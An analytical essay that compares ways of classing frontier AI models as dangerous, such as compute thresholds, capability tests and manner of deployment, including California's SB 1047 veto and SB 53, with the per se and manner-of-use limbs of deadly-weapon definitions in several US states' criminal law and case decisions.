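# Classing frontier AI models as dangerous: capability thresholds, manner of deployment and the example of US deadly-weapon law

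## Dangerous in itself or dangerous as used: the question and its terms

US state criminal law classes firearms and certain other objects as deadly weapons by category, while nearly any other object can count as one because of how someone used it. Legislators who write special rules for the most capable AI models face a similar choice between classing a model as dangerous because of what it is and looking at how people use it. California's governor and legislature disagreed over that choice in 2024, and the comparison with weapons law makes their disagreement easier to follow.

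### A pistol and a kitchen knife

Suppose one man hits someone with a pistol and another cuts someone with a kitchen knife. In Massachusetts a prosecutor could charge both with assault and battery by means of a dangerous weapon, a more serious crime than ordinary assault and battery. (Many states say "deadly weapon" instead.) In each case the prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the man touched the victim, that he meant to, and that he did it with a dangerous weapon.

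The cases differ in the weapon used. The state's official jury instruction, *Assault and Battery by Means of a Dangerous Weapon* (2019), has two versions. In the version for items designed to cause serious injury or death, the judge tells the jurors "as a matter of law" that the item is a dangerous weapon. They need only find that the defendant touched the victim with it. A light tap with a pistol barrel would be enough, because the prosecution does not have to prove that he used the pistol dangerously.

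For the kitchen knife, the judge would normally read the other version. An everyday item becomes a dangerous weapon when someone uses it in a way that reasonably appears capable of causing serious injury or death. Jurors decide whether that happened by considering the circumstances, the nature, size and shape of the object, and how the defendant handled it. A brick can qualify, and so can a pillow held over someone's face. The prosecutor therefore needs evidence of how the man held the knife, how near he stood and what wounds he left. An appeal court's ruling that an object was a dangerous weapon in one case does not make it one in all later cases. If asked, the judge must also let the jury consider the lesser crime of plain assault and battery.

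The pistol falls under a per se rule (Latin for "in itself"), which classes a thing as dangerous because of what it is, regardless of how anyone used it. The knife falls under a manner-of-use test, under which a thing is dangerous if someone used it, or meant to use it, in a dangerous way on a particular occasion. Massachusetts excludes intended use from the test and has jurors judge the item's potential for harm as a reasonable observer would have seen it.

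Classing something as dangerous has an effect only through the penalties or duties that a legislature attaches to the class, and through the way the class divides up the work of proof. The judge's declaration about the pistol leaves the jury with one less question to decide and the prosecutor with one less thing to prove. Thresholds save regulators work in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. On that basis, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and nobody has to show that a given bank has done anything risky. Thresholds are somewhat crude, since most risks rise gradually and a threshold divides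 them at a single point.

### What a frontier model is

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by running examples through the program. General-purpose models can write, program, translate and analyse images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Lists of frontier models go out of date quickly. Bommasani and colleagues named eight as of March 2025. Fourteen months later, Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, named seven, and no model is on both lists. A statute that named its models would need rewriting every year, so drafters try to describe them instead, but they do not agree on a description. California's current law on frontier models, SB 53, relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations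 used to train a model. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability but sets no fixed figure. Under its definition, the boundary also moves with the tools, permissions and environment that a model works in. If this is right, the definition already combines what a model is with how people deploy it, and a drafter who wants a clean per se rule has to separate the two.

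A model is distinct from the system built around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An AI agent is also a system, one that can plan and carry out a multi-step task with little human supervision.

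### From training to release

Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and refine the model in post-training. Finally, they build it into a system and deploy the system.

Testing can happen before or after that last step. Testers try to find out what the model can do, where it fails and how someone might abuse it. A poor result does not always mean a weak model, because results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and time testers use to bring out the most the model can do.

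A company can use a finished model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Release to outsiders takes two main forms. With closed weights, customers send requests to a model the company controls, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. With open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the company cannot recall the copies.

The meaning of "deployment" varies. Bengio and colleagues use it for both internal and external use. In California's SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and giving it to an outside tester does not count. The law covers internal use through separate duties. For example, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their use of their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in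 November 2026, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections: containment during research, close monitoring of internal use, and safeguards against misuse at scale once the public has access.

"Manner of deployment" is broader than any of these stages. It covers who has access to a model, for what purpose, with what tools and safeguards, and how much the model may do unsupervised. It is the closest equivalent in AI to the way a person uses an object such as a knife.

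### Capability, risk and harm

People who argue about dangerous models often use "capability", "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define capability as what tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm is the injury or loss itself.

A case from the spring of 2026 shows the difference between capability, risk and harm. Anthropic and OpenAI had models so good at attacking and defending computer systems that, as Sexton recounts, both companies limited access to selected organisations to speed up the patching of security holes. The restriction left the models' capabilities unchanged but lowered the risk that a criminal would use them. If a criminal had gained access and brought down a hospital's network, that would have been harm.

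Bommasani and colleagues make the same point with a knife, whose safety is a separate question from its safety on a playground. They also recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53 contains a version of this idea, under which a developer need not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that a reader could find in much the same form elsewhere.

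A per se rule normally depends on capability or a proxy for it. A manner-of-use test depends on conduct, and in the Massachusetts case on conduct that has already reached a victim. Waiting for such conduct is tolerable for knives, but much less so for the events that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Bommasani and colleagues observe that people can reliably predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The difficulty is that predictions about AI models are nowhere near as reliable.

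### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered only very large models, defined by the computing power and money spent on training them. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios's *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

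Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, described the key question as whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected that the bill did not consider "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it would have applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and escape the bill, leaving the public with a false sense of security.

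These two complaints call for different repairs. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, then size is a poor guide to danger and the bill was underinclusive, because it missed dangerous cases. A drafter can fix that with a better per se rule, for instance one based on how well a model performs at a dangerous task. The complaint about basic functions is that the bill was overinclusive, because it caught harmless cases. A better measure of the model would not fix that, since a highly capable model can also do trivial work. The drafter would have to look at how the model is deployed. Newsom's phrase "actual risks" covers both complaints, which makes the veto message sound more like an argument for a manner-of-use test than it is.

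The remedy Newsom hinted at also has a problem. By high-risk environments, lawmakers usually mean hospitals, courts or power grids. A model able to help someone make a biological weapon could do so through an ordinary chat window, which they don't usually count as high-risk. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A deployment test that satisfied him would have to work in advance, so it could not be modeled on the Massachusetts instruction, which a judge reads out after the stabbing.

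Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as GZERO Media reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. Newsom asked three scholars to lead the study that became the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, as the Office of the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). Analysts for the California State Assembly described the new bill as much narrower than the old one and as relying mainly on transparency. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents.

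Yet SB 53 still identifies frontier models by training compute, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Deploying a model in a high-risk environment adds no duties. The legislators conceded in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that addressing it might require another law. Newsom had criticised the use of a size threshold in 2024, but he signed one into law in SB 53, with lighter duties than the 2024 bill had proposed.

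### What a drafter has to settle

Anyone writing or judging a rule that classes something as dangerous must decide what to class, when to class it, and who must supply the proof.

A weapon is an identifiable object, but the things a law could class as dangerous in AI include the weights, the system around them, a particular use, and the company responsible. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible measures into properties of the developer (such as headcount), the cost of development (such as training compute), properties of the model (such as its score on a test of hacking skill), and impact (such as the number of commercial users). They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. Test results suit a legislature worried about misuse of a dangerous skill, and measures of impact suit one worried about large-scale disruption. Sexton points out that rules written for models will not cover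 agentic products such as OpenAI's Codex, because those products are systems.

When a model can be classed as dangerous depends on the evidence used. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results require a model to test, and impact shows only after release. A legislature cannot sensibly impose a duty earlier than the fact that triggers it. As Bommasani and colleagues note, a company that learns only after deployment that it has crossed a threshold can hardly have followed special rules about its training data. Pressure for early classification is growing, some of it from developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that nobody should continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) without structured safety documentation. Under a rule like that, classification would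 happen during training, long before any customer has used the model.

In a criminal trial the prosecutor bears the burden of proof throughout, and the per se rule only lightens it. A regulator is at a greater disadvantage, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting companies decide alone whether a rule covers them, citing an earlier AI policy in New York as evidence that many may then not comply. Outsiders can check some measures more easily than others. An independent tester with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but checking a figure for training compute may require monitoring the computers, and the size of a training data set may be impossible to observe from outside.

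A drafter can also shift the burden of proof by requiring what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The developer usually writes it. Under such a rule, the developer would have to show that its model is safe enough to keep training or to release, whereas the Massachusetts prosecutor has to prove that the knife was dangerous.

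## How US state statutes decide what counts as a deadly weapon

How much a prosecutor must prove about a knife depends on which part of the state's definition covers knives. Texas, New York, Wisconsin, New Mexico, Massachusetts and Colorado combine a per se rule with a manner-of-use test, but they draw the boundary between the two in different places. Lawyers call the two parts of such a definition the per se limb and the use limb. The states' definitions often differ by only a word or two, and courts have spent decades working out the effect of those words.

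### Design and use in Texas

Section 1.07(a)(17) of the Texas Penal Code defines a deadly weapon in two paragraphs. Paragraph (A), the per se limb, covers "a firearm or anything manifestly designed, made, or adapted" to kill or seriously injure. Paragraph (B), the use limb, covers anything "capable of causing death or serious bodily injury" in the way it is used or intended to be used. The Code defines serious bodily injury as injury that kills, creates a substantial risk of death, permanently disfigures the victim, or takes away the use of some part of the body for a long time. A cut that needs a few stitches would not normally qualify.

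The boundary between the paragraphs comes from *McCain v. State*, a March 2000 opinion of the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases. Tywoo McCain had kicked in a woman's kitchen door and punched her repeatedly. During the attack she saw a long, dark object sticking out of his back pocket and feared it was a knife. It was a butcher knife with a nine-inch blade, which police later found on him. But there was no evidence that McCain had touched the knife, mentioned it or displayed it in any other way, and a lower appeals court reduced his conviction from aggravated robbery to robbery.

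The prosecutors argued that the butcher knife fell under paragraph (A) because an object made for the kitchen can count as a weapon when an attacker uses it as one. The judges disagreed, holding that paragraph (A) concerns only an object's physical characteristics. The words "designed, made, or adapted" cover different ways of acquiring those characteristics. A factory can produce a weapon, or someone can assemble one from other objects or modify a harmless object until it becomes one. If use could also bring an object under (A), paragraph (B) would have no purpose. The word "manifestly" narrows (A) further by excluding objects with an obvious other purpose, such as kitchen knives, utility knives and straight razors. The judges thought it excluded butcher knives too.

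The prosecutors won anyway, under (B). The court emphasized the word "capable". The attacker only has to intend a use in which the object could cause death or serious injury, even if he does not cause or want that harm. Threatening someone with the object is such a use, even if he would never carry out the threat. A jury could therefore find that the knife in McCain's pocket was a deadly weapon. The same court later explained that jurors could reasonably infer he carried it to stab the woman if he needed to.

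This is a generous reading of "intended use", given that McCain apparently never reached for the knife. The judges denied equating possession with use. They wrote that the prosecution would have needed additional facts if his clothes had hidden the knife completely.

### Lists and degrees of likelihood

New York has separate names for the two categories. Under section 10.00 of the state's Penal Law, a "deadly weapon" is either a loaded weapon that can fire a potentially lethal shot or one of the items the statute lists, such as a switchblade, dagger, blackjack or metal knuckles. A "dangerous instrument" is any instrument, article or substance, including a vehicle, that is "readily capable" of causing death or serious physical injury in the circumstances in which someone uses it, or tries or threatens to use it. A kitchen knife is therefore never a deadly weapon, however someone uses it, but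 it can easily be a dangerous instrument.

Using separate terms for deadly weapons and dangerous instruments lets a legislature attach different consequences to each. In New York, a robber who is merely armed with a deadly weapon commits first-degree robbery, while one who has only a dangerous instrument commits it if he uses the instrument or threatens its immediate use. A legislature also has to keep a closed list up to date. New York's list includes both plastic and metal knuckles, a distinction that would be unnecessary under a test based on the injury an object could cause.

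Wisconsin's definition, in section 939.22(10) of its statutes, covers any firearm, loaded or unloaded, electric weapons such as stun guns, and any device designed as a weapon and capable of causing death or great bodily harm. Any other object must be "calculated or likely" to cause such harm in the way someone uses it or intends to use it. "Likely" is more demanding than the Texas word "capable", since many things that could kill a person probably won't.

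Wisconsin also counts as a dangerous weapon any ligature or other object that a person uses on someone's throat, neck, nose or mouth to impede breathing or blood flow. This is a per se rule about a use. If the attacker used a scarf, the prosecutor must prove what the attacker did with it, but not that doing so was likely to kill. The clause shows that a fixed rule can cover a use without leaving a jury to decide how dangerous that use was. It is therefore a useful example for anybody who wants to write a fixed rule about how companies deploy AI models.

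New Mexico's definition also begins with any firearm, loaded or unloaded. In the copy in Law of Self Defense's *Annotated Statutes of New Mexico*, it continues with any weapon "capable of producing death or great bodily harm", "including but not restricted to" daggers, brass knuckles, switchblades, bowie knives and butcher knives. The Texas judges thought a butcher knife had too obvious a domestic purpose for their per se limb, which depends on what an object is plainly for. New Mexico's list, by contrast, extends to weapons "with which dangerous cuts can be given", and a butcher knife can give such cuts whatever its intended purpose.

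### A riding crop in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts statute on assault and battery "by means of a dangerous weapon" does not define the term, so judges have largely decided what it covers. The state's jury instruction relies on two categories developed by the courts, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1980) set out in *Commonwealth v. Appleby* as "dangerous per se" and "dangerous as used". Firearms, daggers, stilettos and brass knuckles are usually dangerous per se because they are designed for attack or defence, while pocket knives, razors, hammers and wrenches are not. The court's examples of objects that are dangerous only as used, drawn from cases around the country, include a lighted cigarette, a car door, a German shepherd and a microphone cord around someone's neck.

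In *Appleby*, Kenneth Appleby had used a riding crop to strike a man who lived with him. The judges examined the crop, which was about eighteen inches long and nearly an inch thick at its widest point, with heavy braided leather around a solid leather core. The purpose of a crop is to cause an animal brief pain, so the judges held that it was not dangerous per se. But this one could cause serious injury, and they declined to rule as a matter of law that it was not dangerous as used. They upheld the jury's guilty verdict, though the chief justice expressed reservations about the severity of Appleby's sentence of eight to ten years in prison.

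The victim himself said the blow was glancing and barely connected with his back. The court answered that the law "need not wait until the instrument actually does cause serious bodily harm". An intentional, unjustified touch with a potentially dangerous object can be enough, so the Massachusetts test still depends heavily on capability, despite its name.

The court also said that the meaning of "dangerous weapon" depends partly on the crime. Armed robbery law targets menacing behaviour that frightens the victim, so prosecutors need not prove that a dog used as a weapon in a robbery was actually dangerous. For assault and battery, the weapon itself must touch the victim, and its potential to injure matters more. Courts may therefore read the same definition differently when a drafter copies it from one law into another.

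### How Colorado changed its definition twice

Colorado's legislators have kept almost the same list of deadly weapons since the 1970s but have twice moved the words about manner of use. Before 1981, a deadly weapon was any firearm (loaded or unloaded), knife, bludgeon, or other weapon or substance "which in the manner it is used or intended to be used" could cause death or serious bodily injury. It was unclear whether the words about manner of use applied to the whole list or only to the "other" weapons at the end.

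Colorado's intermediate appeal court assumed that the statute's words about use applied to every item in its list. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed in 1980, in *Bowers* and *McPherson*. It relied on a rule of grammar that courts often use, under which a qualifying phrase applies only to the item just before it unless something in the text suggests otherwise. On that reading, firearms, knives and bludgeons were deadly "by their essential nature", and only other objects needed evidence about use.

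A per se list of this kind leads to disputes because the defendant's best argument is that his object is not on the list. The 1986 article *The Definition of Deadly Weapon Under the Colorado Criminal Code* recounts that the defendant in *Bowers* argued that a full bottle of whiskey was not a bludgeon.

In 1981 the Colorado legislature moved the words about manner of use to the front of the definition, so that they applied to every item on the list, including firearms. Lawyers and judges were slow to notice the change. The Colorado Supreme Court referred in passing to firearms as deadly weapons per se in cases from 1984, 1992 and 1996, and did not examine the change until *Montez v. People* (2012).

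In May 2005 Mark Montez burgled a house in Lakewood, Colorado, and left with a closed gun case that held two unloaded shotguns and no ammunition. Colorado treats burglary as a first-degree crime if, among other things, the burglar "is armed with explosives or a deadly weapon". A jury convicted Montez of first-degree burglary on two counts, one for each shotgun. The prosecution conceded that the conviction could not stand unless a firearm was a deadly weapon per se.

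The prosecutors argued that "intended to be used" referred to the manufacturer's intention. Gun makers intend guns to be capable of killing, so every gun would qualify as a deadly weapon. The judges replied that the word "used" plainly referred to the offender, and that the statute never mentioned manufacturers. They added that, under the prosecutors' reading, anyone who stole a gun collection from a house would commit first-degree burglary, however he handled the guns. The legislature could class firearms as deadly weapons by design, they wrote, "but it has not." They reduced the crime to second-degree burglary.

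The opinion also described three ways the legislature could have done this. It could have left the pre-1981 wording alone, replaced "intended to be used" with "designed to be used", or written that firearms are deadly regardless of intent and that other weapons are deadly only when an offender uses them, or intends to use them, in a deadly manner.

Colorado's *House Bill 13-1043* (2013) classed "A firearm, whether loaded or unloaded" as a deadly weapon and made manner of use matter only for knives, bludgeons and everything else. The bill took effect on 15 March 2013, the day the governor signed it, and the same wording appears in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code*.

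The legislators' motive is less certain. The official summary, in the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Digest of Bills* (2013), describes a firearm as now qualifying "regardless of the manner in which it is used" but gives no reason for the change. *Montez* is the most likely explanation, given the timing and the close match with the court's suggestion. But the same legislature also banned large-capacity magazines and required background checks for private gun sales, in bills the governor signed five days later, so a general wish to tighten gun law could also explain the change.

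The 2013 law did not restore the position of 1980. Knives and bludgeons were deadly weapons by definition then, but a Colorado prosecutor must now prove how the offender used or meant to use them. Under the current text, the two shotguns in Montez's closed case would be deadly weapons. A defence lawyer could still argue that a man carrying off a closed case of unloaded guns is not "armed" with them, a question the court did not have to answer in 2012.

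### A pocketknife, a cooler strap and a life sentence

A knife is often not a deadly weapon per se, so whether it counts as one depends on how it was used. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' April 2025 decision in *Glover v. State* shows how much room this leaves for disagreement, because the judges differed almost entirely over how to describe what happened.

On 10 January 2022, Michael Glover filled a cooler with cigarettes and rolls of pennies at a Buc-ee's convenience store in Terrell, Texas, and left without paying. The cooler and its contents were worth $728.91. An employee, Delbert DeWayne Parks, followed him outside and asked for the goods back, and Glover replied, "Just let me go." Parks grabbed the cooler. As the two men struggled over it, Glover took a folding knife out of his pocket, and Parks threatened to beat him up. Glover kept the knife close to his own body and began cutting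 the cooler's nylon strap. He said, "Come on, DeWayne," apparently having read Parks's name tag. Parks, afraid of the knife, let go and backed away unhurt, and Glover did not follow him.

Police arrested Glover soon afterwards and found the knife, which had a blade of two to three inches. In Texas a robbery becomes aggravated robbery, a first-degree felony, if the robber "uses or exhibits a deadly weapon". The jury found that Glover had done so. He admitted two further allegations that increased the possible penalty, and the trial court sentenced him to life in prison.

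A pocketknife does not qualify under paragraph (A), because it has an obvious peaceful purpose. If Glover had drawn a pistol, paragraph (A) would have settled its classification. He had a knife, so the prosecution had to rely on paragraph (B). Applying the two-step inquiry from *McCain*, the judges asked whether the object could be a deadly weapon under the facts of the case and, if so, whether the defendant used or exhibited it.

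The phrase "under the facts of the case" matters because nearly any hard object could kill somebody in some imaginable situation. Police officers testified that a knife like Glover's could kill, and even the court that ruled for him agreed that it could seriously damage someone's eyes or throat. In an earlier Texas case, an officer testified that a defendant's drill could theoretically be used to bludgeon someone. The court found this insufficient because nothing in the defendant's words or actions suggested that he meant to use it that way.

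Texas courts consider the object's size, shape and sharpness, how the defendant used it, and the defendant's words and threatening actions, including how close he was to the victim. Judges treat these factors as guides, and no single one is necessary.

There was no real dispute about several of them. The knife was pointed and sharp enough to cut nylon, and the two men were close enough to pull at the same cooler. Parks also testified that Glover never swung the knife or pointed it at him. The courts disagreed about how to interpret Glover's words and his cutting of the strap.

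In May 2024 the Court of Appeals in Dallas found the evidence insufficient. Glover had made three fairly mild remarks and cut a strap, but he had not hurt, slashed at or threatened anyone. The court relied on its 1994 decision about a robber who cut a woman's fingers while cutting her purse strap but showed no intent to injure her seriously. That decision required the prosecution to present evidence of "some assertive conduct" that demonstrated such an intent. The court reduced Glover's conviction to robbery, reversed the life sentence and sent the case back for resentencing.

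The Court of Criminal Appeals restored the conviction and the life sentence. Judge Yeary, writing for five of the nine judges, thought the Dallas court had looked almost exclusively at the strap. Glover could have had two purposes at once, cutting the strap and frightening Parks into letting go. A jury could find an implied threat in the words "Let me have it", followed by the knife and then "Come on, DeWayne." At such close quarters, holding the blade near his own body did not make Parks much safer. The cut strap was also evidence that the knife could do serious harm.

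The second step was easier to establish. A robber uses or exhibits a deadly weapon if he employs it in any way that helps him commit the crime. Parks gave up the cooler after seeing the knife, and a jury could reasonably conclude that the knife was the reason.

The two courts disagreed partly about the law. The Dallas judges wanted evidence that Glover intended to inflict serious harm. Since *McCain*, the higher court had required only an intended use in which the object could inflict such harm, and that includes intimidation. The judges also differed, in practice, over how much to defer to the jury. Both courts were supposed to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict and ask whether any rational jury could have reached it. But the Dallas judges objected that the only evidence of Glover's intent was Parks's uncorroborated testimony, and jurors normally decide whether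 to believe an uncorroborated witness.

Judge Walker, joined by three of the other judges in the majority, wrote separately and reached the same result without relying on a threat. The surveillance video missed the struggle, so Walker used photographs of the cooler to work out where the blade had been. Glover had cut a short hand strap near the middle. He would have had little reason to cut a strap that only he was holding, since that would have left Parks with the intact one. So Parks was probably holding the cut strap, and the knife must have passed very close to his hand. Walker concluded that the way Glover actually used the knife made it a deadly weapon, even if he only meant to cut the strap.

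Walker's argument is the more careful of the two because it relies on the position of the knife, not on a guess about what "Come on, DeWayne" meant. But a cut hand counts only if the injury could have been serious in the statutory sense, for example by causing lasting loss of use, and Walker mostly asserts that it could have been, with little argument. Two more judges agreed with the result without joining Yeary's opinion, and two dissented. In 2026 Glover petitioned the US Supreme Court.

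The Texas legislature could have avoided this dispute by naming folding knives in paragraph (A), but the law would then have put a thief who cuts a strap with one in the same class as a thief who holds one to somebody's throat.

### What the offender must do with the weapon

Even under a per se rule, the prosecutor usually has to connect the weapon with the crime. Each state sets the required connection in its definition of the offence, separately from its definition of the weapon. For assault and battery in Massachusetts, the weapon must touch the victim. For aggravated robbery in Texas, the robber must use or exhibit it. For burglary in Colorado, the burglar only has to be armed.

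Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's *“Use” of a deadly weapon; defined* (2023), a jury instruction for cases pending or filed from the end of 2023, a defendant used a deadly weapon in an assault if the weapon was present at some point in the encounter, the victim knew about it or had reason to know from what the defendant said or did, and the defendant intentionally used its presence to help commit the assault. If a man commits an assault while carrying a hidden pistol that his victim has no reason to suspect, he has a deadly weapon under New Mexico law but has not used it.

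A law on AI models likewise needs one part that identifies the covered models and another that specifies which company actions, such as training a model, using it internally or selling access to it, trigger a legal duty. Colorado's experience is a reason to draft the two parts separately. *Montez* was a dispute about whether stealing a gun should count for as much as carrying one, and the legislature could have settled it by rewriting the burglary law without changing the definition of a deadly weapon.

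The table sets out the six definitions, with the connection to the crime where it bears on what the prosecutor must prove.

| State | Per se limb | Use limb | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Firearms; anything manifestly designed, made or adapted to kill or seriously injure | Anything capable of causing death or serious bodily injury as the defendant used it or intended to use it | Per se: what the object is. Use: that it could cause such harm under the facts of the case; a threat can be enough. Aggravated robbery: also that the robber used or exhibited it |
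| New York | Closed list of "deadly weapons": loaded guns able to fire a potentially lethal shot, and named items such as switchblades and metal knuckles | "Dangerous instrument": anything readily capable of causing death or serious physical injury in the circumstances | Per se: that the object is on the list and, if a gun, that it was loaded. Use: the circumstances of actual, attempted or threatened use |
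| Wisconsin | Firearms, loaded or unloaded; electric weapons; harmful devices designed as weapons; any object used to impede breathing or blood flow | Any other device calculated or likely to cause death or great bodily harm as used or intended | Per se: what the object is or, for strangulation, what the attacker did with it. Use: that serious harm was the aim or was likely |
| New Mexico | Firearms, loaded or unloaded; named weapons such as daggers and butcher knives | Other weapons capable of causing death or great bodily harm | Firearm: what the object is. Unlisted weapon: that it could cause such harm. Assault: also that the victim knew or had reason to know of the weapon, and that the defendant used its presence |
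| Massachusetts | Objects designed and built to cause death or great bodily harm, such as firearms and daggers | Any other object that is dangerous as used | Per se: what the object is. Use: that the defendant handled it in a way that reasonably appeared capable of causing serious injury or death. Assault and battery: also that it touched the victim |
| Colorado (since 2013) | Firearms, loaded or unloaded | Knives, bludgeons and anything else capable of causing death or serious bodily injury as used or intended | Per se: that the object is a firearm. Use: how the offender used it or meant to use it. First-degree burglary with a weapon: also that the burglar was armed with it |

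## Where the weapon definitions give wrong answers

Most state definitions always count firearms as deadly weapons and leave juries to judge other objects by their use. The results can look odd, since an empty gun counts as a deadly weapon, a sharp knife in a pocket usually does not, and a drunk driver's car sometimes does. Judges have disagreed about each of these results, and a drafter can see from their disagreements where the wording will be hard to apply.

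### Guns that cannot fire

Colorado, Wisconsin and New Mexico expressly count unloaded firearms as deadly weapons. Texas judges do the same, though the state's statute does not expressly say so. As Judge Meyers explained in *Adame v. State* (2002), a Texas prosecutor who relies on the per se limb does not have to show that the firearm was loaded or could have killed anyone. One practical reason for such a rule is that a robber who escapes takes the gun with him, so nobody else can say whether it was loaded. That reason does not apply when the police find the gun and it is empty or broken, and judges in other states have given other reasons.

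In Kansas, a robbery victim's fear can make an object a dangerous weapon. Tabitha Carter robbed a Dollar General store in Wichita and pulled out a Taser, and the two clerks raised their hands. Kansas law makes a robbery aggravated when the robber is "armed with a dangerous weapon". Carter argued that a Taser is not one, because its makers design it to avoid killing or seriously injuring people. Writing for the Kansas Court of Appeals in *State v. Carter*, Judge Leben (2018) held that this made no difference. Under a 1989 decision of the state's supreme court, an object is a dangerous weapon in a robbery if the robber uses it to convince the victim that it is dangerous and the victim reasonably believes so. Kansas courts had already counted a starter pistol, an unloaded BB pistol and a gun too defective to fire. On this reasoning, what the victim saw is part of the crime, because robbery by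 threat consists of a threat and the victim's response to it.

The trial court had also ordered Carter to register her address periodically as a violent offender, a duty that applies to anyone who uses a "deadly weapon" in such a crime. Here the appeal judges disregarded the clerks' fear and asked whether the Taser, as Carter used it, was likely to cause death or serious injury. The prosecution had offered no evidence that it was, so they cancelled the registration but let the conviction stand. The duty applies when an offender uses a deadly weapon, Leben wrote, "not when someone perceives a BB gun as a Glock pistol." The same Taser was therefore a dangerous weapon under the robbery statute but not a deadly weapon under the registration statute. The difference makes some sense, since the robbery statute concerns what the victims went through and registration concerns how dangerous the offender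 is. But another panel of the same court had used the victim's view for registration in 2010.

In 1989, Maryland's highest court rejected a test based on the victim's belief and chose an objective one, which Judge Cathell (2000) restated in *Handy v. State*. Under that test, an object is a dangerous or deadly weapon if it was designed for combat, if the robber could immediately use it to inflict serious harm, or if he actually used it in a way likely to do so. An unloaded gun qualifies because a robber can swing it as a club. A light plastic toy gun generally does not, however frightened the victim was. The judges argued that the legislature seems to have borrowed the phrase "dangerous or deadly weapon" from an older law against carrying concealed weapons, which could not have depended on a victim's fear because concealed weapons are out of sight.

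An objective test can still be broad. The robber in *Handy* pepper-sprayed a letter carrier in the eyes and ran off with the mail bag. He argued that pepper spray only disables people long enough for the user to get away. The court held that it qualified on each of the three grounds.

The two states differ on toy guns. Under the Kansas rule, a jury could presumably count one as a deadly weapon if the victim reasonably believed it was real. Maryland's rule seems better here, because the threat is already part of the crime of robbery, and extra punishment for a weapon makes more sense as a response to extra danger. There is still an argument for the Kansas rule, since the robber chose the object for its effect on the victim, who can't ask to inspect it. Maryland's reason for counting an empty gun is weak, however. If the gun counts because it makes a good club, a wrench should count too, and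 it no longer matters that the object is a gun.

### Capable now, or capable once completed

BB guns are not on the Texas list because they drive their pellets with compressed air, and Texas law counts only guns that use an explosion or burning material as firearms. Prosecutors therefore have to rely on the use limb, which requires the object to be "capable" of causing serious harm. Whether an empty BB gun meets that test depends on whether "capable" refers to the gun as it was during the robbery or as it would be with pellets in it.

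Bobby Adame pointed a BB gun at a convenience store clerk and demanded all the money. A police investigator testified that the gun could cause serious injury if fired at a person, but nobody testified that it was loaded. An appeals court in Waco threw out the jury's finding that Adame had used a deadly weapon, because the prosecution had not shown that the gun was loaded and so had not shown that it could seriously hurt anyone.

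In March 2002 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals reinstated the deadly-weapon finding in *Adame v. State*. Judge Hervey, writing for six of the nine judges, said that whether the gun was loaded "is not significant in this analysis". It was enough that a gun of this kind could cause serious injury when fired. Hervey added that the jury could infer the gun was loaded anyway, since it is reasonable to suppose that people who rob convenience stores load their guns.

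Meyers agreed that Adame should lose, but wrote separately "for the simple reason that an unloaded gun can't be fired." On the majority's reading, a weapon need only be capable of serious harm at some point in its existence. A slingshot with no rock, a bow with no arrow and a stick of dynamite with no fuse would then all be deadly weapons, because each would work once someone supplied the missing part. Meyers thought Texas courts had always considered the particular object on the particular occasion, and cited a 1976 case in which an unloaded air pistol did not count. Hervey thought that case depended partly on the robber never having pointed the pistol at the victim's face.

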